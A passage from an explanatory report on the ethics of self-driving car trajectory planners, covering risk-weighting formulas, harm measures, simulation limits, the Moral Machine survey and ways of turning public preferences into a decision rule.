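| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

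Compared with the selfish planner, the planner with the survey weights cut harm to vulnerable road users by more than half, from 3.41 to 1.50. Harm rose by 0.51 for the car's occupants and from 3.16 to 4.23 for people in other vehicles (the third column minus the fourth). Total harm fell by only 2%, so the main effect was to shift harm from vulnerable road users to people inside vehicles.

Most of this improvement came simply from counting everyone's risk. The planner that used only average risk did almost as well for vulnerable road users and had the lowest total harm. Adding the other two terms reduced harm to vulnerable road users by another 0.08 but increased total harm by 0.31. These differences are smaller than the harm in a single severe crash, and Geisslinger and colleagues note that the simulations produced few accidents. The results therefore give little reason to prefer combining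 the three terms to using average risk alone.

The worst-harm term did badly alone, with total harm nearly as high as the standard planner's. This fits the objection that the term avoids very unlikely disasters by accepting likely injuries that are only slightly less severe. The inequality term alone was best for vulnerable road users, but it greatly increased the harm to the car's own occupants.

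The limit on acceptable risk made more difference than the choice between the better planners. When Geisslinger added a limit of one in 100,000 to the planner with the survey weights, the total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00, but its distribution across the three groups hardly changed.

### Principles that oppose each other

Later in 2023, Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo criticised the planner in a comment in the same journal. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, the two objected that the team had taken some of the principles out of context and that the principles may directly conflict in certain scenarios.

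The worst-harm term is an obvious target for the first objection. Rawls proposed giving priority to the worst-off as a principle for a society's basic institutions, which shape people's whole lives. The planner applies it to two seconds of driving, where the worst-off person is whoever would suffer the worst injury in a crash that will probably never happen.

Geisslinger's own measurements support the second objection. The thesis compares where the car would be after two seconds if it followed the trajectory that ranks best under each principle. These positions are often close together, but for every pair of principles, there are scenarios where the two positions are more than 10 metres apart on average.

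Combining the principles in a weighted sum is useful only because they sometimes disagree. When they do, the weights determine which principle takes priority, so the result is only as well justified as the weights are. So far, the main support for the weights is a survey that mostly reached young men in Germany.

In the discussion chapter of his thesis, submitted in October 2023, Geisslinger does not name Kirchmair and Paulo. He presents the planner as a first suggestion, taking an engineer's approach of trying to improve on what exists, and does not claim that the chosen principles are complete.

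In a 2025 book, Paulo and Kirchmair argue more broadly that a justified answer must consider both moral theory and public opinion, and that regulators should write rules in a form that software can apply. In a review, Hölzer finds this persuasive but thinks the recommendations are hard to put into practice because the book lacks an engineer's perspective.

### Risk from the other driver's side

Tolksdorf and colleagues object instead that the Munich planner estimates every risk from the car's own point of view. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes a slower one through its blind spot and then pulls in ahead of it. The self-driving car has planned the manoeuvre and detected enough room, but the other driver has not seen it coming and may brake or swerve in surprise, so the manoeuvre is riskier from that driver's point of view.

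They say the Munich planner ignores such differences, both in what road users know and in how badly a crash would hurt them. The criticism about knowledge is fair, since the planner uses only the car's own predictions. But the planner does account for differences in harm, because the speed-change formula calculates each party's harm separately, and a pedestrian's is far higher than a driver's.

Their own planner can minimise what they call egoistic risk (to the car itself), altruistic risk (to other road users) or collective risk (the average of the two). The risk to another road user depends partly on how well that person can predict the car. The planner treats the car's actual planned trajectory as other drivers' best guess of where it will go. It then adds uncertainty around that guess, which the researchers set to low, moderate or high.

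This uncertainty changes how the car drives. In one merging scenario, a car that minimised collective risk sped up and took a narrow gap between two vehicles when they could predict its movements well. When they could not, it slowed down and joined behind the second vehicle, where the gap was larger. So considering other people's risk does not always make a car more hesitant.

Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner slightly raises the car's own risk and usually lowers everyone else's by more. This advantage is in the risk that the planner calculates, not in injuries. It also depends heavily on one kind of situation, because 547 of the 683 scenarios are variations on a single T-junction. Another 71 involve merging, and the remaining 65 come from recordings of a US highway.

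The altruistic planner had the worst overall result. At the T-junctions, it even came closer to the nearest vehicle than the egoistic planner did, with an average distance of 3.6 to 4.0 metres compared with 4.1.

The researchers predicted movements with Wale-Net, the Munich team's own network. They noticed that it often predicted physically impossible movements and was too confident, particularly about the first moments. Whenever a prediction required too much acceleration, they replaced it with a simpler one in which the vehicle keeps its speed and rate of turn. Wale-Net's flaws also cast some doubt on the Munich results, because the collision probabilities there depend on the same network, and an overconfident prediction can make the risk of hitting a nearby cyclist appear close to zero.

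### Traffic that does not react

In both sets of simulations, the other road users follow fixed paths whatever the self-driving car does. Every planner meets the same traffic, so any difference in the outcome comes from the planner. The simulations can therefore show that a change in the score moves risk from one group to another, and in which direction.

The simulations are much weaker evidence about how many people would get hurt. Simulated drivers don't brake for a car that turns in front of them, as real drivers do. Some of the crashes, such as a vehicle slowly running into the back of the self-driving car, would never happen on a road. The scenarios are also unusually hard. In a 2023 competition based on CommonRoad, the winning planners solved only 36% of them in the first phase and 50% in the second.

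Caution can even look dangerous in a simulation where other traffic doesn't react to the car. When Geisslinger tightened the limit on acceptable risk from one in 100,000 to one in a million, total harm rose from 12.00 to 12.73. Geisslinger explains that a car that slows down or stops gets hit because the cars behind it don't slow down. On a real road, the stricter limit might well have been safer.

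The team did not test the responsibility term because nobody else in the simulations could react, so avoiding a crash was always up to the self-driving car. The simulations also cannot show whether pedestrians would take advantage of a car that always stops for them, or behave more carefully around one that takes their responsibility into account.

Testing on real roads would also require faster software. The planner is supposed to choose a new trajectory every 100 milliseconds, but on a single core of a laptop processor, the prototype takes about 2.7 milliseconds per trajectory, or 270 milliseconds for 100 trajectories. Predicting the movements of five other road users adds about 85 milliseconds. Almost all the extra computing time is spent estimating probabilities and harm, and almost none on the ethical terms. Geisslinger expects that using a faster programming language and calculating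 many trajectories in parallel would solve the problem.

In a February 2023 press release, *Autonomous driving*, TUM said the team would test the software on the street in EDGAR, the university's research vehicle. EDGAR is a converted Volkswagen with a safety driver on board. When Geisslinger submitted the thesis that October, installing the software in EDGAR was still future work.

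## Why realistic consequences are hard to define

The Munich planner's formulas all start from estimates of how likely a collision is and how badly it would hurt each person. In *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge (2024) listed the terms that must be turned into numbers for this kind of planner to work, and the measures engineers have used for them. Measures of harm include the change in speed, the angle of impact, a head injury criterion and several injury scales. Measures of collision probability include the time left before impact and how far the vehicles' predicted positions overlap. Defining these terms involves value judgements, because the choice of measure can change which person the car drives towards.

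### A unit for harm

Goodall considers money the most obvious unit for measuring consequences, because insurers already estimate what crashes cost. But a car that minimises cost will hit the cheaper of two vehicles whenever it has a choice, for example by doing $4,000 of damage to one parked car instead of $20,000 to another. This shifts crashes from people with new cars to people with old ones, which is one reason Goodall wanted a safety metric that does not depend on the insurance industry's standards.

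Official figures for the value of preventing a death avoid this problem, since they are the same for everyone. But governments use them to decide whether to spend money on slightly reducing a small risk to many people. It doesn't follow that a car may kill a particular person to prevent $10 million of damage.

Using an injury scale avoids putting a money value on harm, but it still requires ranking injuries. The Munich planner counts the chance of a serious injury or worse, so a badly broken thigh bone counts as much as a death. Suppose one trajectory has a 10% chance of killing a cyclist and otherwise leaves the cyclist unhurt, while another has a 15% chance of breaking the cyclist's thigh. The first trajectory is better by the Munich measure, although the second would be better if only deaths counted. But counting only deaths would also mean ignoring a 50% chance of paralysing someone for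 life. There is no agreed way to weigh death against lifelong injury, and Hölzer lists how to weigh different injuries among the questions that any useful legislation has to address.

Physics doesn't settle the matter either. To demonstrate their method of estimating risk, Tolksdorf and colleagues used a severity function based on the energy of the impact:

*s* = *w* · *m*ₑ*m*ₒ / (2(*m*ₑ + *m*ₒ)) · *V*

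Here *m*ₑ and *m*ₒ are the masses of the car and the other road user, *v*ₑ and *v*ₒ are their speeds, and *w* is a weight that depends on which parts of them collide. *V* is *v*ₑ² + *v*ₒ² in a head-on collision and *v*ₑ² − *v*ₒ² when the car runs into the back of a slower vehicle.

This function can give strange results as a measure of harm to people. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary car of the same mass, the fraction in the middle is 375. If it hits a 75 kg pedestrian at the same speed, the fraction is about 36. With equal weights, hitting the pedestrian scores less than a tenth as much as hitting the car, because a light body absorbs little energy even when the impact kills. A designer would have to give pedestrians a much larger weight to correct this, and choosing that weight is again a moral judgment.

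The speed term has a similar problem. If one car is travelling at 80 km/h and the other at 60, *V* is 10,000 for a head-on collision and 2,800 for a rear-end one, so the head-on collision counts as 3.6 times as severe. But the energy that the vehicles absorb depends on the square of their relative speed. Their relative speed is 140 km/h in the head-on collision and 20 km/h in the rear-end one, which makes the head-on collision 49 times as severe. In their tests, Tolksdorf and colleagues gave side impacts the largest weights and rear-end collisions the smallest, but they set these weights by hand rather than fitting them to injury data.

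### Which facts should count

More accurate predictions of injury would solve some of these problems but create others. Suppose a car cannot avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet. As Goodall pointed out, a car that minimises injury will hit the one with the helmet.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the crash would kill a rider with a helmet 40% of the time and a rider without one 60% of the time. Always hitting the helmeted rider would lead to 4 deaths in 10 such crashes. Ignoring helmets and choosing at random would lead to 5, but it would be fairer to careful riders. But if riders learn that wearing a helmet makes them a target, some may stop wearing one, and the calculation for a single crash does not include the deaths that follow.

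The same problem arises with cars. A planner that predicts a severe crash could reduce the expected harm by aiming for the vehicle with the better safety rating, whose owner may have paid extra for that safety. It could also use crash compatibility, which describes how much damage one type of vehicle does to another, to steer towards the type that would be damaged least. Goodall called this morally unacceptable even though it may improve safety overall.

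Crash statistics would also justify targeting people by age, sex and sobriety. Goodall quotes Leonard Evans's figures from US records of fatal crashes. When two similar cars collide, a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of about the same age, and a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. A drunk driver is twice as likely to die as a sober one. A car that could recognise these traits and was programmed to minimise deaths would therefore hit the man, the 20-year-old and the sober driver.

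Even with perfect statistics, the choice of which driver to hit depends on whether the planner counts deaths or years of life lost. Suppose the 20-year-old can expect to live another 60 years and the 70-year-old another 15. The older driver is three times as likely to die, so for every 60 years of life lost by hitting younger drivers, 3 × 15 = 45 are lost by hitting older ones. The planner would therefore hit the younger driver if it minimized deaths, but the older driver if it minimized years of life lost.

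A designer can refuse to use such facts. German law forbids distributing risk by personal characteristics, as Poszler and colleagues note, and a European standards body recommends using physical properties such as speed and mass instead. But leaving a fact out is also a moral choice, because it accepts some extra deaths in order to treat people alike. Somebody has to decide which facts to leave out, and some physical facts are also personal. A helmet is equipment, but wearing one is a personal choice. A pedestrian's height affects injuries, but it also separates children from adults. The Munich planner distinguishes people only by type of road user, so it predicts the same injury for a healthy 20-year-old pedestrian as for a frail 80-year-old.

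### People the car cannot see clearly

Today's cars cannot reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status, according to Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz and wrote the article as a doctoral student. The cars also cannot always tell how many people are present, partly because people in a group hide one another from the sensors. A rule to save the larger group may therefore depend on a number that the car doesn't have.

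A car that cannot recognise these traits can still treat people differently because of them. Children are harder to detect than adults because they are smaller. Poszler and colleagues cite research showing that lidar picks up trucks more easily than pedestrians, and that object-detection software may struggle to recognise people with darker skin.

Suppose a car has to pass close to either an adult or a child. It always detects the adult but misses the child one time in ten. When it misses the child, its planner calculates no risk on the child's side and steers that way. Even a very large weight on children's safety would not prevent this, because the planner would multiply it by a risk of zero.

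Hölzer separates such effects by their cause. Some come from the physics of the sensors, and engineers can reduce but not eliminate them. Others come from training data that contains too few examples of some groups, or from testing that reports only an average. To fix these, engineers need to label the training data by group and check the results by skin tone and body size, so a car may need training on traits that its planner must ignore. Hölzer wants policymakers to decide how much unequal treatment they will accept where technical limits make some unavoidable.

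### What happens after the first move

In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) objects that a trolley case involves a single choice, whereas a self-driving car makes one decision after another with incomplete information. She describes the car's situation with a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting under uncertainty.

In this model, the world is in some state *s*, such as "the pedestrian is about to step out", which the car cannot observe directly. The car holds a belief, which gives a probability for each possible state. It takes an action *a*, receives new sensor readings and updates its belief. A policy tells it which action to take for each belief, and the best policy is the one that maximises the expected sum

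E[ Σ *γ*ᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ]

where *r* is the reward at each step *t*, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

So the consequences of an action, and therefore its value, depend on what the car does afterwards. Slowing a little for a pedestrian at the kerb, for example, may be right because it gives the car another tenth of a second to see what the pedestrian does. With five possible actions at each of ten steps, there are almost ten million sequences, without counting the different ways anyone else might act. Roff notes that finding an exact solution is often infeasible, so engineers simplify the problem and lose any guarantee that the result is the best one.

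Other people's intentions are also hard to infer from their movements. Goodall describes a study in which Virginia Tech researchers fitted cars with sensors and tried to identify near-crashes from the data. The data often looked like a near-crash when a driver sped towards a queue and then, as planned, switched into an empty turning lane at the last moment. To tell the two apart, the researchers had to watch video of the driver's face for signs of alarm. A self-driving car has even less information when it predicts what another driver will do.

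A swerve makes prediction even harder because everyone nearby may react to it, including people the car has not detected. Leaving the road adds hazards that the car may know almost nothing about. Hölzer mentions changes in the surface, reduced control, rolling over and hitting obstacles. The car would also have to estimate whether leaving the road could cause further accidents and how bad they would be. The bridge example used a single invented number to represent all of this.

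*Response*, a reply to a commentary on a virtual-reality study of moral decisions in traffic, argues that sorting situations into categories, each with its own rule, would not work as a way to avoid probabilities. Real situations vary continuously in many ways at once, so a set of categories will miss some combinations, draw arbitrary boundaries or grow too large for anyone to understand. This is a good argument for using probabilities, but it does not make them easier to estimate.

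### How far ahead to look

Every planner has to limit how far ahead it considers consequences, and the planners described so far look about two seconds ahead. Within that time, the Munich planner counts only the highest risk to each person. Tolksdorf and colleagues instead add up the risk at every moment, giving later risks less weight, and the designer chooses how quickly that weight falls.

Their planner also leaves out collisions between other road users. Suppose the car brakes hard, and the driver behind swerves to avoid it and hits a cyclist. The planner doesn't count this crash because the car wasn't part of the collision. A planner that ignores such crashes may choose manoeuvres that keep its own car from hitting anyone but make the surrounding traffic more dangerous.

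Other consequences take months or years to appear, because people learn how the cars behave. The Munich team worries, for example, that pedestrians will take advantage of cars that always stop. Suppose a more cautious design halves the chance of hitting someone who steps out, but people then step out three times as often. The number of people hit rises by half, even though the car made the safer choice every time.

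Trust has similar effects. Goodall asked who would buy a car that might protect a stranger at the expense of the buyer's family. Suppose human drivers cause 10 deaths per billion kilometres, self-driving cars that slightly favour their passengers cause 8, and impartial ones cause 7. If half of all traffic switches to cars that favour their passengers, the average falls to 9. If only a fifth switches to impartial cars, because buyers dislike them, the average falls only to 9.4, so the less fair cars would save more lives.

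These numbers are invented too, and manufacturers could easily abuse the argument because it gives them a public-interest reason to do what already benefits them. Goodall feared that a company could hide a preference for its own customers in a complicated neural network, where it would show up only in long-term crash statistics.

Roff also considers what she calls second- and third-order effects. For example, shops might use self-driving cars to deliver to wealthy neighbourhoods but have little reason to serve poor areas that lack supermarkets. Cities might put up barriers to keep pedestrians away from the cars. Hölzer adds that many people who drive for a living could lose their jobs. These consequences result from putting self-driving cars on the road at all, and a car's choice between two trajectories will have little effect on them.

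A consequentialist can still consider long-run effects when choosing the design. But the design that does the most good over ten years may not minimise expected harm in each encounter. For example, a car might have to be slightly less accommodating to people who step out in front of it. Its designers would then be exposing some people to more risk now to influence how others behave later, and they would need good evidence about that behaviour.

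### Safety, risk and harm

People who agree that a self-driving car must be safe may still disagree about what "safe" means. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) compares how engineers, lawyers and the public use the word. Engineers usually call something safe if its risk is acceptably low. In everyday language, and in some legal definitions, "safe" means no danger at all.

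Poszler and colleagues mention that EU legislation gives one death per ten million hours of driving as an example of a target. At that rate, a million cars that each drive an hour a day would kill about 37 people a year. An engineer could call those cars safe because they meet the target, but many people hearing this would think it meant that nobody would die.

Nolte and colleagues also reviewed UN, EU, German and British rules for self-driving cars and found that none clearly defines safety or risk. Under the UN and EU rules, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than with a competent and careful human driver, but the rules don't define risk itself. The British law requires cars to be acceptably safe, which at least allows for some remaining risk.

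The German rules contradict themselves. One passage requires the authorities to withdraw a car's permit if danger to life and limb "cannot be ruled out", which, taken literally, would ban every car. Another allows the level of danger that is normal in local traffic. The rules also imply in one passage that the cars must be as safe as human drivers and in another that they must be safer.

"Harm" is also hard to define. Poszler and colleagues limit it to physical injury. The international standard for safety terms, which Nolte and colleagues quote, adds damage to property and the environment. Nolte and colleagues would also include anything that violates what people value, such as their mobility. By that definition, a car that waits behind a cyclist slightly harms its passengers by delaying them. If harm means only physical injury, the delay has to be scored as something other than harm.

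Vague words are more dangerous in software because software follows them literally. Goodall illustrates this with the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being. A car that followed this law literally might never leave the driveway, and it could not brake hard to avoid a crash because that might give its passengers whiplash.

### Is a rough estimate better than none?

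Defenders of harm calculations can reply that every alternative also distributes risk, but without calculating it. They can add that a planner only has to rank the trajectories correctly, which it can do even when its harm estimates are far off. If every estimate is 30% too low, for example, the ranking stays the same. And if one trajectory is safer for everyone than another, it ranks higher on any sensible scale of harm.

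Poszler and colleagues give a worked example, with invented risks, that helps test this reply. A car can hit an oncoming vehicle, the vehicle in front, a wall or a pedestrian on the pavement. A limit on risk rules out hitting the pedestrian. For the other three trajectories, the planner halves the risk to people in vehicles, because they are better protected, and counts a pedestrian's risk in full. It then calculates the total risk and the inequality, which here is the sum of the differences in risk between each pair of people, and averages the two. The table gives the figures without intermediate rounding.

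| Trajectory | Total risk | Inequality | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the oncoming vehicle | 0.245 | 0.495 | 0.370 |
| Hit the vehicle in front | 0.310 | 0.640 | 0.475 |
| Hit the wall | 0.310 | 0.850 | 0.580 |

Hitting the oncoming vehicle has the lowest total risk and the lowest inequality, so it ranks first however the designer weighs the two. If inequality gets no weight, second place depends on rounding. Hitting the wall and hitting the vehicle in front tie at a total risk of 0.310. The published version rounds each person's risk before adding, which gives 0.31 for the wall and 0.32 for the vehicle in front, so the wall comes second.

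Some errors can also change which option ranks first. If the risks of hitting the oncoming vehicle are 29% higher than estimated, and the other estimates are correct, hitting the vehicle in front becomes the better choice. An error of that size is plausible, given how differently the severity functions above rate the same crash. The effect on the ranking depends on whether the error affects all the trajectories alike or only one of them.

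Errors that affect only one trajectory are most likely when the options are very different, such as braking in the lane and driving off the road. Choosing the option with the lowest estimated harm then favours options whose harm the car has underestimated, a problem that decision theorists call the optimiser's curse. Suppose braking would do 10 units of harm, and the car estimates this correctly. Leaving the road would do 12, but the car's estimate is equally likely to be 6 or 18. That estimate is right on average, but half the time it is 6 and the car wrongly leaves the road.

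A planner can guard against this by adding a penalty for uncertainty. The planners described so far allow for uncertainty about where other vehicles will be, but they treat the severity function as certain. A fuller test would recalculate the ranking with a range of plausible weights and injury curves to see whether the same trajectory always came first.

Rough estimates would be good enough in many everyday situations. With almost any reasonable numbers, a car would slow down near a child on a bicycle, because a few seconds' delay does so little harm. The estimates are least reliable in a close choice between two serious crashes. Every car running the same software also repeats the same mistake, so a small error in the severity function can put the same group of people at a disadvantage in every city where the cars operate. When different plausible numbers lead to different rankings, the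 calculation has not found a best trajectory, and the designers need another way to choose, such as braking by default or judging which trajectory people would accept.

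## What people say a car should do

If different plausible estimates of harm make different trajectories look best, a designer could ask the public which one the car should take. Researchers have asked millions of people questions like this through websites, surveys and driving simulators. Some have also worked out how to turn the answers into a rule a car could follow. But the answers depend heavily on the wording of the question and the options offered.

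### Forty million decisions

The largest of these studies is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from visitors in 233 countries and territories.

Every question shows a self-driving car that is about to crash and cannot save everyone. The visitor sees what will happen if the car stays on course and if it swerves, and clicks on the outcome they think is better. In each outcome, one group of up to five characters dies and another survives. The 20 kinds of character include babies, doctors, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats.

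Questions come in sessions of 13. One is completely random, and the other 12 test six traits (species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status) twice each. The website also randomly varies which group the car will hit if it stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This lets the researchers isolate the effect of one trait by averaging over the others.

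The result for each trait is a difference between two probabilities. For age, the chance of sparing younger characters was 0.49 higher than the chance of sparing older ones. Since one side always dies, visitors spared the younger side about 75% of the time and the older side about 25%. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine differences.

| Preference | Difference in the chance of being spared |
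|---|---|
| People over pets | 0.58 |
| More characters over fewer | 0.51 |
| Young over old | 0.49 |
| Legal crossers over jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| Higher social status over lower | 0.35 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 |

These averages do not show how opinion divides. The figure for social status would be 0.35 if every visitor spared the higher-status person about two-thirds of the time, but also if 35% of visitors always did so and the other 65% paid no attention to status. In the second case, most visitors might be happiest with a car that ignores status.

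Awad and colleagues also grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their nine scores were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin America, France and places with French ties. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two. The Southern cluster had a weaker preference for sparing people over pets, and strong preferences for sparing women and fit characters.

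Some of these differences follow economic conditions. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly, and visitors from countries with a weaker rule of law were more tolerant of jaywalkers. Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality may affect people's moral preferences. If so, a car that copied local opinion would treat poor people worst in the most unequal countries.

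The researchers warn policymakers against treating the results as conclusive. Visitors chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries' populations. The website also presented every death as certain and every character's age and status as known, but a real car could not be certain of these things.

### What people do at the wheel

Clicking on a picture is very different from driving. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, had people steer a virtual car towards two obstacles, which could be objects, animals or people, and choose which one to hit. A very simple model described the choices well. It gives each kind of obstacle one number and predicts that drivers will usually spare the one with the higher number. Drivers chose less consistently when they had less time, which the researchers saw as an argument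 for leaving such decisions to software.

Two later virtual-reality studies tested more specific factors. In *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018), drivers considered the victims' ages and would drive onto a pavement to save more lives. Many were also willing to sacrifice themselves. In *Human Decisions in Moral Dilemmas are Largely Described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2019), drivers mostly spared the larger group, and other factors had only a limited influence.

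People therefore favour saving more people in how they act as well as in their survey answers. The evidence on self-sacrifice is weaker, because driving into a virtual wall doesn't hurt the driver.

### A car for other people to buy

The kind of self-driving car people want on the road may differ from the kind they want to own. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, who later helped create the Moral Machine, studied this in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), which Science in the Classroom reproduces with annotations as *Driving on autopilot*. In the first study, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

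Participants in the later studies also wanted other people to buy cars that save the most lives, but for themselves they preferred a car that always protects its passengers. They opposed a law that would require cars to save the greater number, and they were less willing to buy a car subject to such a law.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is called a social dilemma. Suppose a million people share a road network that has 1,000 crashes a year in which a car must kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians. If every car protects its passenger, 10,000 people die, and each person's risk is 1 in 100. If every car saves the larger group, 1,000 people die, and each person's risk is ten times lower, at 1 in 1,000. But if everyone else has a car that saves the larger group, a person who switches to a protective car cuts their own risk from 1 in 1,000 to almost nothing, while adding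 a 1 in 1,000 chance that ten other people will die. If everyone switches, each person's risk goes back to 1 in 100.

The same people can give different answers when asked how all cars should behave and when asked which car they would buy. The first question suits a regulator, whose rule would apply to everyone. But if the regulator ignores the answers to the second, people may keep driving their old cars.

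### Turning votes into a rule

A car needs a decision rule as well as a list of preferences, because it will meet situations that nobody has voted on, and voters disagree about how much each trait matters. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) built such a rule from the Moral Machine answers of 1.3 million people.

The method describes each option as a list of numbers, *x*, such as how many people of each kind will die and whether the car swerves. It then fits a list of weights, *β*, to each voter's answers. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives the option's utility for that voter. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model adds some random noise. The probability that the voter prefers option *x* to option *y* is

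P(*x* over *y*) = Φ(*β* · (*x* − *y*))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84%, and 2 gives 98%. The fitted weights make the voter's answers most likely. One session provides only 13 answers, fewer than there are kinds of character, so the weights for a single voter are rough.

The researchers then average the weights of all the voters, so the car doesn't have to run a million separate models. When it faces a dilemma, it uses the average weights to calculate each option's utility and chooses the option with the highest. The researchers also proved that a class of voting rules would all pick the same option from the averaged model, including the Borda count, in which voters rank the options and each option earns points for its place in the ranking.

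Averaging can still overrule a majority. Suppose a car will kill two people if it stays on course and one if it swerves. Three imaginary voters give these weights to each death and to swerving:

| Voter | Each death | Swerving | Utility of staying | Utility of swerving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Second | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Third | −3.2 | −0.2 | −6.4 | −3.4 |
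| Average | −1.2 | −0.73 | −2.4 | −1.93 |

Swerving has the higher average utility, so the car swerves. But the first two voters would each choose staying about 79% of the time, and if all three voted on this dilemma repeatedly, staying would win about 53% of the votes. The third voter has more influence because their weights are larger. In this model, large weights mean that someone answers consistently, not that they care more. A person who applies one simple rule without exception can therefore outweigh two people who find the case difficult.

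How much this matters depends on what the vote is for. One view is that voting produces a fair compromise between people who disagree. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), which builds on the same method, instead looks for rules whose results come close to an approximate "ground-truth" ethical principle, treating each vote as a noisy measurement of the right answer. If 1,001 voters each have a 60% chance of being right, independently of one another, the majority is almost certain to be right. A shared bias that lowers each voter's chance to 40% makes the majority almost certain to be wrong, and adding voters then makes a wrong result even more likely.

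### Adding a third answer

A Moral Machine visitor who thinks that gender should not matter still has to choose whether the car kills the man or the woman. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that such forced choices create preferences that people don't have. They asked 2,352 people in the US and the UK how to program self-driving cars. About half had to choose which group to save, while the rest could also choose to treat both groups equally.

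In a published reply, Awad and colleagues objected to the wording of the third answer. The first two answers mentioned killing, but "treat equally" did not, so it may have sounded as if nobody would die. Bigman and Gray had tried to rule this out with a second study of 843 Americans, in which the third answer was to decide whom to kill and whom to save without considering the trait in question.

| Question | Chose the first group when forced | Chose "treat equally" | Chose the reworded answer |
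|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men? | 87.7% | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Children or elderly people? | 96.1% | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| More people or fewer? | 99.6% | 39.7% | 17.9% |

The most striking change was for social status. Hölzer reports that support for saving people of higher status fell from 79.7% to 12.7% once equal treatment was an option. The 12.7% is consistent with the reworded study, in which 84.7% chose to ignore status. That study had no version that forced a choice, so the comparison is probably between two different groups of people, but a gap this large is hard to explain by a difference in samples.

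Lawfulness was the only personal trait that most people in the second study still wanted the car to consider, with 53.1% wanting it to spare people obeying the law over people breaking it. This gives some public support to the idea behind the Munich planner's responsibility term, but doesn't show how large the term should be.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from sliders, one for each trait, that visitors could adjust after the 13 dilemmas. The middle of the scale meant treating both sides equally. Among 585,531 people who adjusted them, the preferences for saving humans, larger groups, the young and legal crossers remained strong. Social status was the clear exception, as visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but favoured equality on the sliders. However, each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's own answers, and Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair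 suggest that people may have been reluctant to contradict those answers.

Both methods support ignoring status and saving more people, but they differ on age, which is probably the hardest of these traits for a regulator to handle. Awad and colleagues expect a strong backlash the first time a self-driving car sacrifices a child.

### A table with its numbers reversed

Sources disagree about the 17.9% for equal treatment in the last row. Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, cite it together with the 81.6% who wanted to save more people. They call the preference for protecting the larger group perhaps the most important finding of their book. Hölzer found the numbers reversed in the supplement to Bigman and Gray's paper, with 81.6% for equal treatment. He pointed out that if that were right, the book would lose a central piece of its evidence.

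The error is in the supplement. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair explain in a note that its table reverses the numbers for this question, which Bigman confirmed to them. The other results support the correction. Rewording the third answer made it less popular for age and gender, so it would be odd if the same change had doubled its popularity here. Bigman and Gray also name lawfulness as the only substantial difference between their first two studies, and a change in the majority view on saving more people would have been another.

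### Ignoring a trait is only half a rule

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that people want impartiality, meaning that certain facts should not influence the decision. A car instructed to treat a man and a woman equally still needs a rule for deciding which of them to hit. It could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate, hitting a man in one crash and a woman in the next.

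These rules can lead to very different results. If a car can kill either one person or three, choosing at random kills the three half the time. In another example, a car will kill a mother and her child unless it swerves, and swerving either way kills only one of them. Staying on course is impartial but kills both. A better rule would first exclude the option that kills both and then choose at random between the other two.

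Researchers tested the three simple rules on 102 people, who each answered nine questions about age, gender and status. The third answer to each question was one of these impartial rules. People chose the impartial answer 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating. By topic, they chose it 90% of the time for gender, 74% for status and only 41% for age.

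Support for ignoring age fell each time researchers made the third answer more concrete, from 77% to 61% to 41%. The samples differed and the last one was small, so some of the drop may be chance. Still, the drop suggests that many people favor treating young and old equally in the abstract but reconsider when they see what the car would do.

Staying on course is also harder to define for a self-driving car than for a trolley on a track, because the car's planner keeps replacing its trajectory. Its designers would have to define which trajectory counts as the course. If a car has already begun to move around a parked van, for example, staying on course could mean finishing that manoeuvre or keeping to the lane.

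### Can the majority be wrong?

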